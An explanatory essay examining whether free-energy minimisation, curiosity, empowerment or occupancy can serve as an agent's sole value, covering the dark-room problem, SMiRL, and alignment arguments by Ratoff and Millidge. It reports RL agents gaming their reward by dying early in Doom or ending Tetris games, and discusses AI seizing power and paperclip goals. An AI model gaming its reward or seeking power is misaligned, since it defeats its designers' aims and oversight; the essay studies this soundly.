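An organism usually cannot calculate its surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston proposes that it reduces a substitute, called free energy, which *Brain activity and cognition* gives in this form:

F = −ln p(*s* | *m*) + D( q(θ) ‖ p(θ | *s*) )

Here *s* is the sensation, *m* is the organism's model, and θ is the hidden cause of the sensation. The organism's belief about the cause is q(θ), and p(θ | *s*) is the belief it would reach by perfect reasoning. D measures the gap between these two beliefs and is never negative. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprisal, so an organism that keeps its free energy low must also have low surprisal.

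Suppose a man hears scratching at his window. It could be his cat or a branch, and beforehand he thought each equally likely. His model gives scratching a probability of 0.4 if the cat is there and 0.1 if it is the branch. Overall, scratching had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, so its surprisal is 2 bits. If he still thinks the cat and the branch are equally likely after hearing it, D is 0.32 bits and his free energy is 2.32 bits. If he reasons perfectly, he gives the cat a probability of 0.8, D falls to zero and his free energy falls to 2 bits. Thinking more about this noise can't reduce it further. To do better, he has to change what he hears next, for example by letting the cat in.

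*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* explains that free energy can also be written as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from where it started, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the sensation. Of the man's final 2 bits of free energy, 0.28 are complexity, from changing his mind, and 1.72 come from imperfect accuracy, because even his best guess did not make scratching certain.

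Friston's starting point suits fish better than it suits some artificial agents, which, as Bostrom pointed out, need not value their own survival. A guided missile tracks its target skilfully and destroys itself when it arrives. A defender could reply that the missile's model gives a high probability to hitting the target, so it "expects" the explosion. But then low surprisal only means doing whatever the missile's makers built it to do, and every well-made device would have that "value".

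### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, they should apparently find somewhere dark and quiet and stay there. A comment on *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes a paper by Friston in which friends and colleagues "invariably" respond that they should close their eyes or head for a dark room.

The problem is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an agent can live in any one of three rooms:

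| Room | What happens there | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Closet | The sensation is always the same | 0 bits |
| Workshop | Each of four actions gives its own sensation 90% of the time, and otherwise one of the other three, equally often | 0.63 bits, if the agent repeats one action |
| Street | One of 16 sensations, all equally likely | 4 bits |

The workshop figure is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(30), because each of the three unusual sensations has a probability of one in thirty. An agent that has learned these probabilities and wants only low surprisal picks the closet.

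Planning further ahead does not keep the agent out of the closet, because the longer it expects to live, the more it gains by moving there. Suppose it has never been in the closet, so that moving there adds 10 bits of surprisal. The lower surprisal in the closet makes up for those 10 bits in 3 moments if the agent comes from the street, and in 16 if it comes from the workshop.

The workshop also shows the difference between a sensation being common and being well predicted. If the agent uses all four actions equally often, all four sensations become equally common. An agent that only counts sensations then averages 2 bits, so it would do better to pick one action and repeat it forever. An agent that predicts each sensation from the action it has just taken averages 0.63 bits whichever actions it uses, so it can use the whole workshop freely, though it still prefers the closet.

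Friston and colleagues reply, in an imagined conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher, that surprise depends on the kind of creature. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an organism minimises H[*S* | *m*], the average surprise of its sensations given its own model, rather than H[*S*], their average surprise in themselves. The model includes beliefs from natural selection, such as an aversion to dehydration, so most animals would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in one.

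Suppose a woman's built-in prior gives the closet's darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024 and divides the rest equally among the other twenty sensations. Darkness then has a surprisal of 10 bits at every moment, and any sensation in the workshop or the street has a surprisal of about 4.3 bits, so she leaves the closet. If a bat's prior gives darkness a probability of one half and divides the rest equally, darkness has a surprisal of 1 bit and each other sensation about 5.3 bits, so the bat stays.

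This answers the objection only if the woman's prior does not change. If she treated it as a record of 1,024 past observations and kept adding to it, then after about a thousand moments in the closet, darkness would have a probability of about one half for her, as it does for the bat. Worley needed the same assumption, that expectations stay fixed however often experience contradicts them, to explain why the prisoner does not come to enjoy his cell. In both cases, the fixed expectation makes the person want to leave.

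The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith does not accept the reply. He has recently repeated the objection, and argues that perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him, as Friston did, that we have to use each creature's own model to work out what it minimises. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone published another version of the problem in 2020. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied to it in *Controlled optimism*, as did Seth (2020).

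*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the objection to any definition of intelligence as maximising an inner reward. An agent with such a reward has some state that gives it the most reward, and that state is its equivalent of the dark room. The paper's example is a machine whose inner reward comes from cleaning dirty clothes. Familiarity differs from other inner rewards only in that the state that maximises it can be one where nothing happens.

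### Agents rewarded for familiarity

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) tested familiarity as an agent's only reward in *SMiRL*, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". At each step the agent acts, reaches a new state *s* and receives the reward log p(*s*), which is minus the surprisal. The probability comes from a simple statistical model of the states the agent has met so far in the episode, and the program then updates the model to include *s*. Because the same state can earn different rewards at different times, the part that chooses actions receives the model's parameters and the time as well as the current state. "Familiar" here means seen often, and in most of the experiments the record resets with each episode.

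One test used a small version of Tetris, with a 4 × 10 board and pieces made of three squares. The model recorded how often a block had filled each position on the board. If a position had been full a tenth of the time, the agent was penalized 0.15 bits for finding it empty and 3.3 bits for finding it full. As pieces pile up, they fill positions that are usually empty, so clearing rows reduces the penalty. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing games, although nobody had rewarded it for clearing rows or surviving. Agents that sought novelty played worse and worse because they kept building new patterns of blocks.

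Berseth and colleagues got similar results in other environments. In two scenes from the video game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. In a haunted house, the best policy was to search for a door to a safe room, although the door was in a different place each time and searching brought more surprise at first. But the agent did not explore enough to discover this, so the researchers had to add a bonus for visiting new places.

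Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that they become less orderly if the agent does nothing useful. They measured this by comparing each agent's entropy, or average surprisal, with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, the familiarity-seeker's entropy was 11.9 lower than the random agent's, and the novelty-seeker's was only 1.5 higher. In the Atari game Berzerk, the familiarity-seeker's entropy was only 2.9 lower than the random agent's, and the novelty-seeker's was 17.2 higher. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

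Even in the unstable games, the agent found ways to end play early, which the researchers had to block. In Doom it learned to die as soon as possible, because each new life began in much the same state as the last, so they made it invulnerable. In Tetris it quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower to end the game, so they changed the program to clear the board after a loss and continue the same episode. The skilful play therefore came from both a preference for the familiar and an environment the agent could not quit. An agent that wanted to survive would not have needed these changes.

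The objective also did not determine what the agent would build. When the researchers started its record with pictures of a box pattern, it arranged its Tetris pieces into a box, and when they used a checkerboard, it tried to make a checkerboard. They note that its behaviour depends heavily on which observations its state includes.

Later researchers have had some success with familiarity as a small part of a larger reward. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), the agent's main reward concerned energy use, and familiarity had a weight of about 0.12. Adding it made simulated energy use steadier. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares how mice and artificial agents learn, the researchers rewarded familiarity to make their agents more cautious, as mice are, but this did not work. They think the method failed because it penalises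 surprise everywhere, whereas caution is only useful in dangerous places. They got more cautious behaviour with a penalty that grows where the agent's possible actions differ widely in value.

Hugessen, Berseth and colleagues tested what happens when the world is stable. In a maze where nothing moved, their familiarity-seeker stood still, while their novelty-seeker found the goal. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, the familiarity-seeker did better. It caught butterflies, because a caught butterfly stops moving, while the novelty-seeker avoided them. In the original Atari version of Freeway, the familiarity-seeker scored zero.

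They then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards before each episode. After the episode it compares its entropy *H* with the entropy of an agent acting at random:

| *H* − *H*(random) | / *H*(random)

The agent comes to favour whichever reward makes this fraction larger. It learned to seek novelty in the maze and familiarity in Tetris and the large butterfly field, and did well in all three. It chooses between novelty and familiarity by how much difference it can make to its surroundings, in either direction, so its success does not support familiarity as the one fundamental value. The method did not work in Space Invaders and Seaquest. In those games, an agent trained on the game's own score had about the same entropy as one pressing buttons at random, so an agent's effect on entropy did not show how well it was playing.

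Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) made the most recent comparison, in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. They ran each method 15 times on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field. RND and Disagreement reward curiosity, and PRIME is Furutanpey and Dustdar's own method. The maze column gives the share of episodes in which the agent found the exit, averaged over its best stretch of training.

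| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze exit found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |

SMiRL almost never found the exit, which Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute to the dark-room problem. It also caught fewer butterflies than RND in a setting that was supposed to suit SMiRL. This is only weak evidence against SMiRL, because Hugessen and colleagues found that even random movement catches most of the butterflies on a small field. The curious agents did reach the exit, but all of them mostly stopped going there late in training, once there was little left to learn about the maze.

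PRIME rewards an agent for information about how its world works and subtracts a penalty for noise that no amount of learning could remove. In outline, the score for an action is

information gained − λ × irreducible surprisal

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Early on, the agent explores because there is much to learn. As it learns, the information term shrinks to zero, and the agent then prefers whatever is least noisy. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that this avoids the dark-room problem, because the agent has no special liking for empty places. A workshop whose tools always worked would score as well as a closet. But in the workshop described above, each action fails one time in ten. With λ at 0.5, an agent that had learned everything about the three rooms would score 0 in the closet, −0.31 in the workshop and −2 in the street, so it would explore all three and then settle in the closet.

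## Whether familiarity supplies the content of values

Anyone who derives an agent's wants from a preference for the familiar has to explain where its expectations come from. If the agent learns them from experience, we can predict what it will want from its history, but those predictions look wrong for people and useful machines, because such an agent would stay in a closet where nothing unexpected happens. If someone sets the expectations beforehand, the agent could want anything, and its wants come from whoever set those expectations.

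We can see this in the closet and the workshop. The average surprisal of an action *a* is

Σ q(*o* | *a*) × −log₂ p(*o*)

Here q(*o* | *a*) is how likely the agent thinks the action is to lead to sensation *o*, and p(*o*) measures how familiar that sensation counts as being. An agent that goes by what it has learned uses the same probabilities in both places, which is how the closet came to cost 0 bits and the workshop 0.63. Now suppose the agent still knows exactly what each action does, but a designer sets p and never lets it change. Here are three agents with different fixed priors:

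| Agent | Workshop sensation 1 | Workshop sensation 2 | Workshop sensations 3 and 4, each | Closet | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Repeats action 1 in the workshop |
| B | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Repeats action 2 in the workshop |
| C | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.90 | Stays in the closet |

Agent A prefers the workshop, where repeating the first action has a surprisal of 0.64 bits, to the closet, which has 6.64. Agent B also prefers the workshop, but it repeats the second action because repeating the first would have a surprisal of 4.90 bits. Agent C prefers the closet, which has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, to the workshop, which has 5.32. All three know the same facts and minimise surprisal. Someone who knew only that they minimise surprisal could not tell what any of them wanted.

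As a compromise, a theorist might make p partly built in and partly learned. Suppose agent A has spent so long in the closet that experience alone would give the closet a probability of 1. If A's built-in prior and its experience count equally, the closet has a surprisal of 0.99 bits and the workshop 1.64, so A stays. If the built-in prior counts for nine tenths, the closet has a surprisal of 3.20 bits and the workshop 0.79, so A leaves. A switches from staying to leaving when the built-in share reaches about 61%. But A's tendency to go to the workshop still comes entirely from the designer's numbers, and its tendency to stay in the closet comes from habit.

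In living things, natural selection could fix the expectations, as a designer would, which is how Friston replies to the dark-room problem. A built-in expectation of being fed would explain why people want food, but so would the simpler claim that selection gave them a desire for food. Calling the desire an expectation doesn't help us predict what else people want, because we would still have to find out, one at a time, which expectations selection fixed.

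If the theorist relies on learned expectations instead, the theory gives a very strange account of what some people want. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit describes a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering. Such a person may act in ways that cause failure, because this reduces prediction error. Kulveit raises the case as a problem for machines that try to learn people's values by watching them, but it is also a problem for the familiarity theorist. Some people probably do sabotage themselves like this, so expectations may well affect what we do. However, a student who doesn't study because she expects to fail would usually be delighted to hear that she had passed. If familiarity were her only terminal value, she should be disappointed.

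### Turning a goal into an expectation

To turn a utility function into a prior, we raise 2 to the power of each outcome's utility and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

p(*o*) = 2^U(*o*) / Σ 2^U(*o*′)

Suppose a woman with a free afternoon assigns a utility of 3 to the botanical garden, 1 to the library and 0 to a traffic jam. Raising 2 to each utility gives 8, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11, gives her prior probabilities of 0.73 for the garden, 0.18 for the library and 0.09 for the jam. The surprisals are 0.46, 2.46 and 3.46 bits. Each is 3.46 minus the utility, so the plan with the highest expected utility also has the lowest average surprisal. If driving to the garden carries an even chance of getting stuck in traffic, it has an expected utility of 1.5 and an average surprisal of 1.96 bits. Walking to the library has a utility of 1 and a surprisal of 2.46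 bits, so she drives on either calculation.

This conversion can't handle some goals. Suppose a machine values every additional paperclip as much as the last, and there is no limit to how many it might make. The powers of 2 are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum is infinite, so dividing by it gives no probabilities. The conversion also fails for a woman who cannot rank a summer with her father against a summer at the seaside, because she has no single utility function to convert.

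What the prior covers also matters. If it covers only what the agent will see and hear, a mother could satisfy it with cheerful letters from her son, even forged ones. To represent a mother who cares whether her son is really well, the prior has to cover states of the world that she may never observe.

Active inference also rewards information, so a designer who writes goals as priors is also deciding how curious the agent will be. Multiplying all the woman's utilities by 5 would not change her choices if she cared only about utility, but it would raise the garden's prior to 0.999. Suppose an unexplored path would give her 2 bits of information but is 1.5 units worse than her best plan on the original scale. She would take it on that scale, but on the new scale the path is 7.5 units worse for the same 2 bits, so she would keep to her best plan.

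The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing*, cites the *complete class theorem* to show that priors and utility functions are equivalent ways of specifying goals. The statistician Abraham Wald proved this theorem, which is about choices made without knowing the true state of the world, in the 1940s. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day causes her 1 unit of annoyance, carrying it in the rain causes none, and getting caught in the rain without it causes 10. Taking a broken umbrella would cause 1 unit on a dry day and 10 on a wet one. Statisticians call that choice inadmissible because it is never better than taking no umbrella and is sometimes worse. Wald proved that, under certain technical conditions, every admissible policy is the best one for somebody who assigns some particular probabilities to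 the possible states. Leaving the umbrella at home is best for somebody who thinks the chance of rain is below 1 in 11, and taking it is best for somebody who thinks the chance is higher.

These probabilities are beliefs about the weather, and how bad it is to get wet is represented separately. So Wald's theorem alone does not turn a wish to stay dry into an expectation of staying dry. The arithmetic with powers of 2 does, and it can support Millidge's conclusion within the limits above.

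Wald's framework does show how a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in wants. Suppose the woman puts the chance of rain at 0.2. Her expected loss is 2 without the umbrella and 0.8 with it. Her brother puts the chance at 0.5, but for him getting wet is a loss of only 4 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1.6. His expected losses are also 2 and 0.8, so both take umbrellas, and their choices don't reveal which of them thinks rain more likely and which minds getting wet more. A bet could reveal this if it paid each of them £3 if it rains and lost them £2 if it does not. If money is worth as much to them on wet days as on dry ones, he accepts and she refuses.

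### Can an expectation do the work of a desire?

Hume distinguished beliefs, which represent how things are, from desires, which move us to change things. Predictive processing, the theory that the mind works entirely by reducing errors in its predictions, seems to do without desires. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that the name covers two different theories, only one of which does without desires.

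In the version Junker and colleagues call optimistic, a thirsty man falsely predicts that he is drinking, then removes the error by fetching water. In the newer version, he estimates what state he is in and separately holds a preference about what he will observe. He then scores his plans by how well they would satisfy that preference and reduce his uncertainty. Because he can believe that he is thirsty while preferring not to be, Junker and colleagues conclude that he has something very like a desire.

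The philosopher Colin Klein found a difficulty for the optimistic version. The man's prediction that he drinks when thirsty has to survive contrary evidence. Otherwise, after an hour without water, he would revise the prediction instead of going to the tap. But if he learns that the water is contaminated, he ought to revise it at once. He could instead predict that he drinks when thirsty unless the water is contaminated, but he would need similar exceptions for spoiled milk, wells that belong to somebody else and countless other cases. If his desires are separate from his predictions, he can come to prefer bottled water without changing his beliefs about taps. Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "Any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief).

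Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, answers that a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. How strongly it moves us depends on how much weight the brain gives to errors in that prediction. On this account everything in the mind is still a prediction, but the brain has to give some predictions more weight than others, and those weights take over the role of desires. If a man gives great weight to predictions of drinking and little to predictions of dancing, and his neighbour weights them differently, we would ordinarily say that the two want different things.

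Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing can't both stay simple, with only belief-like states, and explain everything about agency. The familiarity theorist faces much the same trade-off. The newer theory explains more, but it does so by treating preferences as separate from beliefs, so it doesn't help him.

### Would a predictive machine absorb human morality?

William Ratoff hopes that learned expectations would make advanced AI safe. In *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021), he gives several reasons to think that future general AIs will work by predictive processing. People might choose that design, it might be the easiest to build, or it might be the only one that can support general intelligence. He argues that these machines would come to value humanity as an end and avoid harming people, "regardless of their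 initial motivation set". If general intelligence does require predictive processing, his conclusion covers every general intelligence, not just the ones people are likely to build.

Millidge reconstructs the argument as follows. A predictive-processing agent learns and acts by minimising prediction error. The human conduct it learns from is mostly moral and contains no successful attempts to take over the world, so an agent that learned to match this conduct would not try to take over the world. The first superintelligent machines will probably be agents of this kind, so they will probably be safe.

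Millidge accepts most of this, with caveats, but does not accept the prediction about what people will build. A machine trained only to match human conduct would behave like an average human, however intelligent it was. It might see a way to seize power but not try, because people hardly ever do such things. But Millidge thinks such a machine would be largely useless, because there are already plenty of average humans and people want superintelligence to do things that humans cannot.

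That seems too dismissive, because a machine that could do an average clerk's work at any hour and for almost nothing would be worth having. But Millidge is right about the tasks that make people want a superintelligence. If nobody has cured a disease, a machine that predicts what chemists will do next will mostly predict more failed attempts.

The word "average" in the safety claim also needs qualification. A good predictor matches what people do in each particular situation, and some situations bring out the worst in them. An accurate predictor given the first half of a swindler's letter will write the second half. And if one in a thousand letters in some kind of dispute contains a threat, a machine that writes a million such letters will include threats in about a thousand of them.

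Knowing how people behave is also different from behaving like them. A machine that has watched a prison for years may predict both the guards and the inmates well. It will act like a guard, an inmate or neither depending on which of them, if any, it predicts it will resemble. Reducing error in its predictions about other people does not determine what it predicts about itself. Ratoff's argument therefore works only if the machine bases its expectations about itself on the decent majority of the people it observes.

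It also needs those expectations to override whatever motives the machine started with. If a machine's initial prior is fixed and it expects a world full of paperclips, it will go on expecting one however many kind people it meets, just as the starving sailor goes on expecting food. So Ratoff needs expectations that change with experience, while Worley and Friston need some that don't. The same expectation can't do both, and a theorist who relies on both kinds has to explain which expectations change and which stay fixed.

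Millidge thinks the machine's safety depends on what its predictions are compared with. If it compares them with its sensations, it learns to match its data, but if it compares the present state of the world with a desired state chosen by its designer, the same error-reducing procedure will pursue that state. He says engineers who use predictive processing to control machines take the second approach and write the desired state as a prior. He therefore counts such agents as an example of the orthogonality thesis. Nothing in the error-reducing procedure favours one goal over another, though whether every goal could be built into a capable mind is a further question.

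Large language models begin closer to Ratoff's machine than to a machine with a designer's prior, because developers first train them to predict human-written text. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview, Kulveit says that people who describe language models as predictive systems are largely reinventing ideas from active inference and predictive processing. But developers usually then train these models to favour some answers over others, which can introduce aims that were not simply the most likely continuation of the text.

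Millidge later proposed a more modest role for prediction in human values. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that people learn concepts such as fairness mainly from language, without being rewarded for it, and that these concepts come to guide behaviour partly through their links with simple reward signals. He calls the account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. If it is roughly right, prediction would help explain how a child understands fairness, but something else would have to make her care about it. She could learn exactly what counts as a fair share of cake by listening to adults and still not mind taking her brother's.

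### Demski's objections to Worley

Abram Demski accepted that we can represent almost any values as minimising prediction error if we choose the right predictions, but he denied that anyone could have worked out the values from that principle. His first objection to Worley's theory was that reinforcement learning often works better when designers add a reward for entering *unpredictable* states, because it makes the agent explore and learn. Natural selection may have done something similar, and it seems unlikely to have done the opposite.

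Worley then appealed to the control system that expects a certain number of errors, but Demski thought the other systems would outweigh it. Suppose ten systems share a brain, and a surprise lowers the scores of nine of them by 1 point each. The tenth would have to gain more than 9 points before the person went looking for surprises. This is possible, and Demski admitted that he was overstating his point, since curiosity probably doesn't seek as much error as possible. But if one system has to outweigh all the others, the theory's explanation of curiosity depends on adding a strong enough liking for surprise, rather than on a dislike of error.

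Demski also suggested that familiarity looks more important than it is. An agent that has learned what works will repeat it, so it will appear to seek the predictable almost regardless of its values. Demski enjoys variety but often eats the same foods, because he has found the ones he likes.

To separate the two explanations, we need something familiar that the person did not choose. Suppose a man's work canteen has served him cabbage soup 250 times, and he has cooked himself curry 50 times, so the soup has a surprisal of 0.26 bits and the curry 2.58 bits. If the canteen starts offering both and he takes the curry, his liking for curry can explain the choice, but his record of past meals can't. Worley accepted that habits can look like this from outside, but maintained that exploring must be built from parts that minimise error. That is a claim about mechanism, which we can't test by observing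 what the man chooses for lunch.

Demski's third objection was that predicting something and wanting it lead to different plans. A farmer who predicts rain on Thursday takes it for granted, so she sows her seed on Wednesday and leaves the sprinklers off. A farmer who wants rain but doubts it will come prepares for its absence by filling her water tank. If wanting rain were just firmly expecting it, the second farmer should leave her tank empty. Worley said he had no answer that satisfied him, but he guessed that we call something a goal when we notice signals going out to produce action, and a belief when the signals stay inside. Demski answered that beliefs and goals can each be close to action or far from it. When we jump in fright, we are acting on a belief about what is there, and people have goals they never act on.

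Most of Worley's replies relied on fixed set points, and Demski doubted that these were predictions. Many animals get far less sex than they want, and sugar was scarce for our ancestors. A set point high enough to keep them searching for either would have been a poor prediction of how much they would find. Demski also asked how fixing a prediction could produce a plan. A weather program forced to predict sunshine would report sunshine every day without trying to change the weather. To make it act, the programmer would have to add a part that learns which actions reduce the prediction error. Another participant pointed out that some predictions extend into the future, since anyone who recognises the opening of "Happy Birthday" already expects the next half-minute of singing. This might help the brain turn predictions into actions, but it would not explain which song somebody wants to hear.

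Worley answered that the brain has no overall goal of minimising error, only many low-level control systems, some of which influence behaviour more than others. By the end he accepted that he might just be talking about homeostatic control, the kind of regulation that keeps body temperature or blood sugar near a set point. Demski asked why they shouldn't then just say that people minimise some kind of error, since Worley had to specify the set points anyway.

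Worley may be right that one kind of mechanism runs throughout the brain, but knowing how a thermostat works does not tell us what temperature it is set to. A body that regulates its temperature, its blood sugar and its need for company has a separate set point for each, so a man who is warm and well fed can still be lonely.

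## Other candidates for the single objective

Babies babble, open cupboards and taste what they find inside, so they seem to be seeking surprises rather than avoiding them. Some theorists therefore propose that novelty, not familiarity, is the basic motive. Others propose control over what happens next, having many possible futures to choose from, or power.

### Curiosity

The simplest way to build a curious agent is to reward it for predicting badly. After each action, its reward is the surprisal of what it observes next:

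*r* = −log p(next observation | present observation, action)

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 48 Atari games and several other simulated worlds. The agents predicted a compressed description of each screen, because errors in predicting raw pixels mostly concern irrelevant details. Although they weren't trained on the game's score, agents using one kind of description scored higher in 75% of the Atari games than an agent that acted at random, and agents using another kind did so in 70%.

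In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, so a curious agent keeps hitting. It also tries to stay alive, because losing its last life restores the complete wall, which it can already predict. The familiarity-seeking agent in Doom had learned to die because a fresh start was predictable. Neither agent's reward included survival, and whether each agent tried to live depended on how predictable a fresh start was.

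Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well partly because designers make games to lead players onwards. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

They also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it, while one that was also curious usually learned to reach it every time. Then they put a television in the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though the agent still reached the goal in some runs. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent can learn everything there is to know about a random source and still be surprised by it, so an agent rewarded for surprise keeps getting rewarded. Of the closet, the workshop and the street, this agent would choose the street, which gives it 4 bits of surprise a moment.

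*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, turned this into a theory of what makes things interesting. If L is the number of bits an observer needs to store what she has seen so far, then

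interest = L(before learning) − L(after learning)

Suppose a woman copies out 1,000 digits. At first she stores each one separately, which takes about 3,322 bits. Then she notices that the same five digits keep repeating, so she needs only those five, about 17 bits, and a short rule for repeating them. The digits are most interesting to her when she notices the pattern, and dull afterwards. If they were random, they would not interest her because she would never find a shorter description, and the noisy television would bore her for the same reason.

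Schmidhuber uses this drive to explain science, music, art and jokes. A physical law, for instance, replaces a long table of measurements with one line. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he had already proposed the drive as the way "human or other intelligent agents function or should function".

Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress explains why a song grows dull after a hundred hearings, which a preference for the familiar does not. But a father may read his daughter the same picture book every night for a month, long after he knows it by heart, and be sorry when she outgrows it. Schmidhuber can account for such cases because his agents can have other rewards too, which makes compression progress one value among several. He says the agents get bored with beauty they already know only when those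 other rewards are absent.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows that how well a curious agent learns depends heavily on how its curiosity is defined. It tests several versions in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells behave predictably, and the other half show 200 fresh random bits at every visit. Two of the rewards tested were published by Schmidhuber in 1991. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent trained with one of them had an average prediction error of 7.11 in the predictable half, compared with 2.94 for the other. Even a perfect model would have an error of 7.07 in the noisy half, so the first agent predicted the predictable cells about as badly as a perfect model predicts noise.

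None of this shows that curiosity is a terminal value for intelligent agents in general. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats prediction error as a rough estimate of how useful new information will be. The agent then overestimates the value of watching the television, because its prediction error stays high while it learns nothing useful. If surprise were the agent's ultimate goal, this would not be a problem, because watching the television would achieve that goal. Researchers call it a problem because they wanted the agent to find the exit and had added curiosity as a means to that end.

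### Empowerment

A man stands in a hallway with four doors. If all of them open, he can choose among four places to be. If two are locked, pushing either one leaves him in the hallway, so he has three possible outcomes. If all are locked, nothing he does makes any difference. Empowerment measures this kind of control in bits:

C = max I(A; O)

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and O is what it observes afterwards. The mutual information I(A; O) is the average surprisal of the observation minus the average surprisal that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. In the hallway, the maximum is 2 bits with four open doors, 1.58 with two and 0 with none. By this measure, a key is worth having even if the man doesn't want to be in any of the rooms.

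An agent that uses all four actions equally often has an empowerment of 1.37 bits in the workshop, because knowing its action cuts the average surprisal from 2 bits to 0.63. Its actions in the closet and the street change nothing it senses, so its empowerment there is 0, and it chooses the workshop.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) because they wanted to avoid designing a new utility function for every case. The title recommends empowerment only when all else is equal. Similarly, a later hypothesis holds that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goals. An agent could follow such a default and still want many other things for their own sake.

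The formula can also reward the wrong kind of control. An agent in front of a mirror can determine much of what it will see just by moving its arms. Measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world, instead of on its own observations, removes the mirror's appeal. That change doesn't fix how the formula treats passwords. Some string of characters that anyone could type today would unlock a fortune in cryptocurrency, so the formula counts that fortune as within a typist's power, although she has no way of finding the string.

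Researchers have recently started to measure empowerment in language model agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) averages the mutual information between an agent's actions and the later states of its environment, using the agent's actual behavior rather than the mix of actions that would maximize that information. The paper proposes this average as a proxy for capability because, if rewards are spread evenly over possible outcomes, an agent with more influence over events will on average collect more reward. A high score would indicate that a model can influence its environment, but not which outcomes it is trying to bring about.

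David Abel compares empowerment with plasticity, which is roughly how far an agent's observations influence its actions. According to SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), he has proved that no agent can maximise both. A general intelligence has to respond to new situations, so it may have to accept less than maximum empowerment.

### Keeping many futures open

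The *maximum occupancy principle* says that agents act so as to keep doing many different things. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, give the value of a situation *s* as the expected total of

γ^*t* × ( α H(action) + β H(next state) )

over all future moments *t*, starting from *s*. H(action) is the average surprisal of the agent's own choice, which is high when it varies what it does. H(next state) is the average surprisal of what happens next, given the situation and the action. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ, a number below 1, makes later moments count for less.

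A dead agent can do only one thing, so both terms stay at zero once it dies. An agent that wants variety therefore avoids starving and looks for food. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as reversing the usual picture, because the agent seeks rewards so that it can keep exploring rather than exploring to find rewards.

In one experiment, a simulated mouse that sought variety shared a small arena with a cat and a single source of food. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled the obstacle in both directions about equally often, while a second mouse, rewarded only for being alive, went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. In another experiment, the agent had to keep a pole from falling off a moving cart. The agent that sought variety swung the pole from side to side, while the one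 rewarded for staying alive held it nearly upright.

A third agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly wandering pet. With β at 0, it left the fence open about half the time, because working the lever gave it another action to take. With β at 1, it almost always left the fence open, because a free pet makes the future more varied. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. Whether the agent freed the pet depended on the β that the researchers chose, much as what the familiarity-seeker pursued depended on its prior. Noise in the agent's surroundings could also attract or repel it, depending on β and γ.

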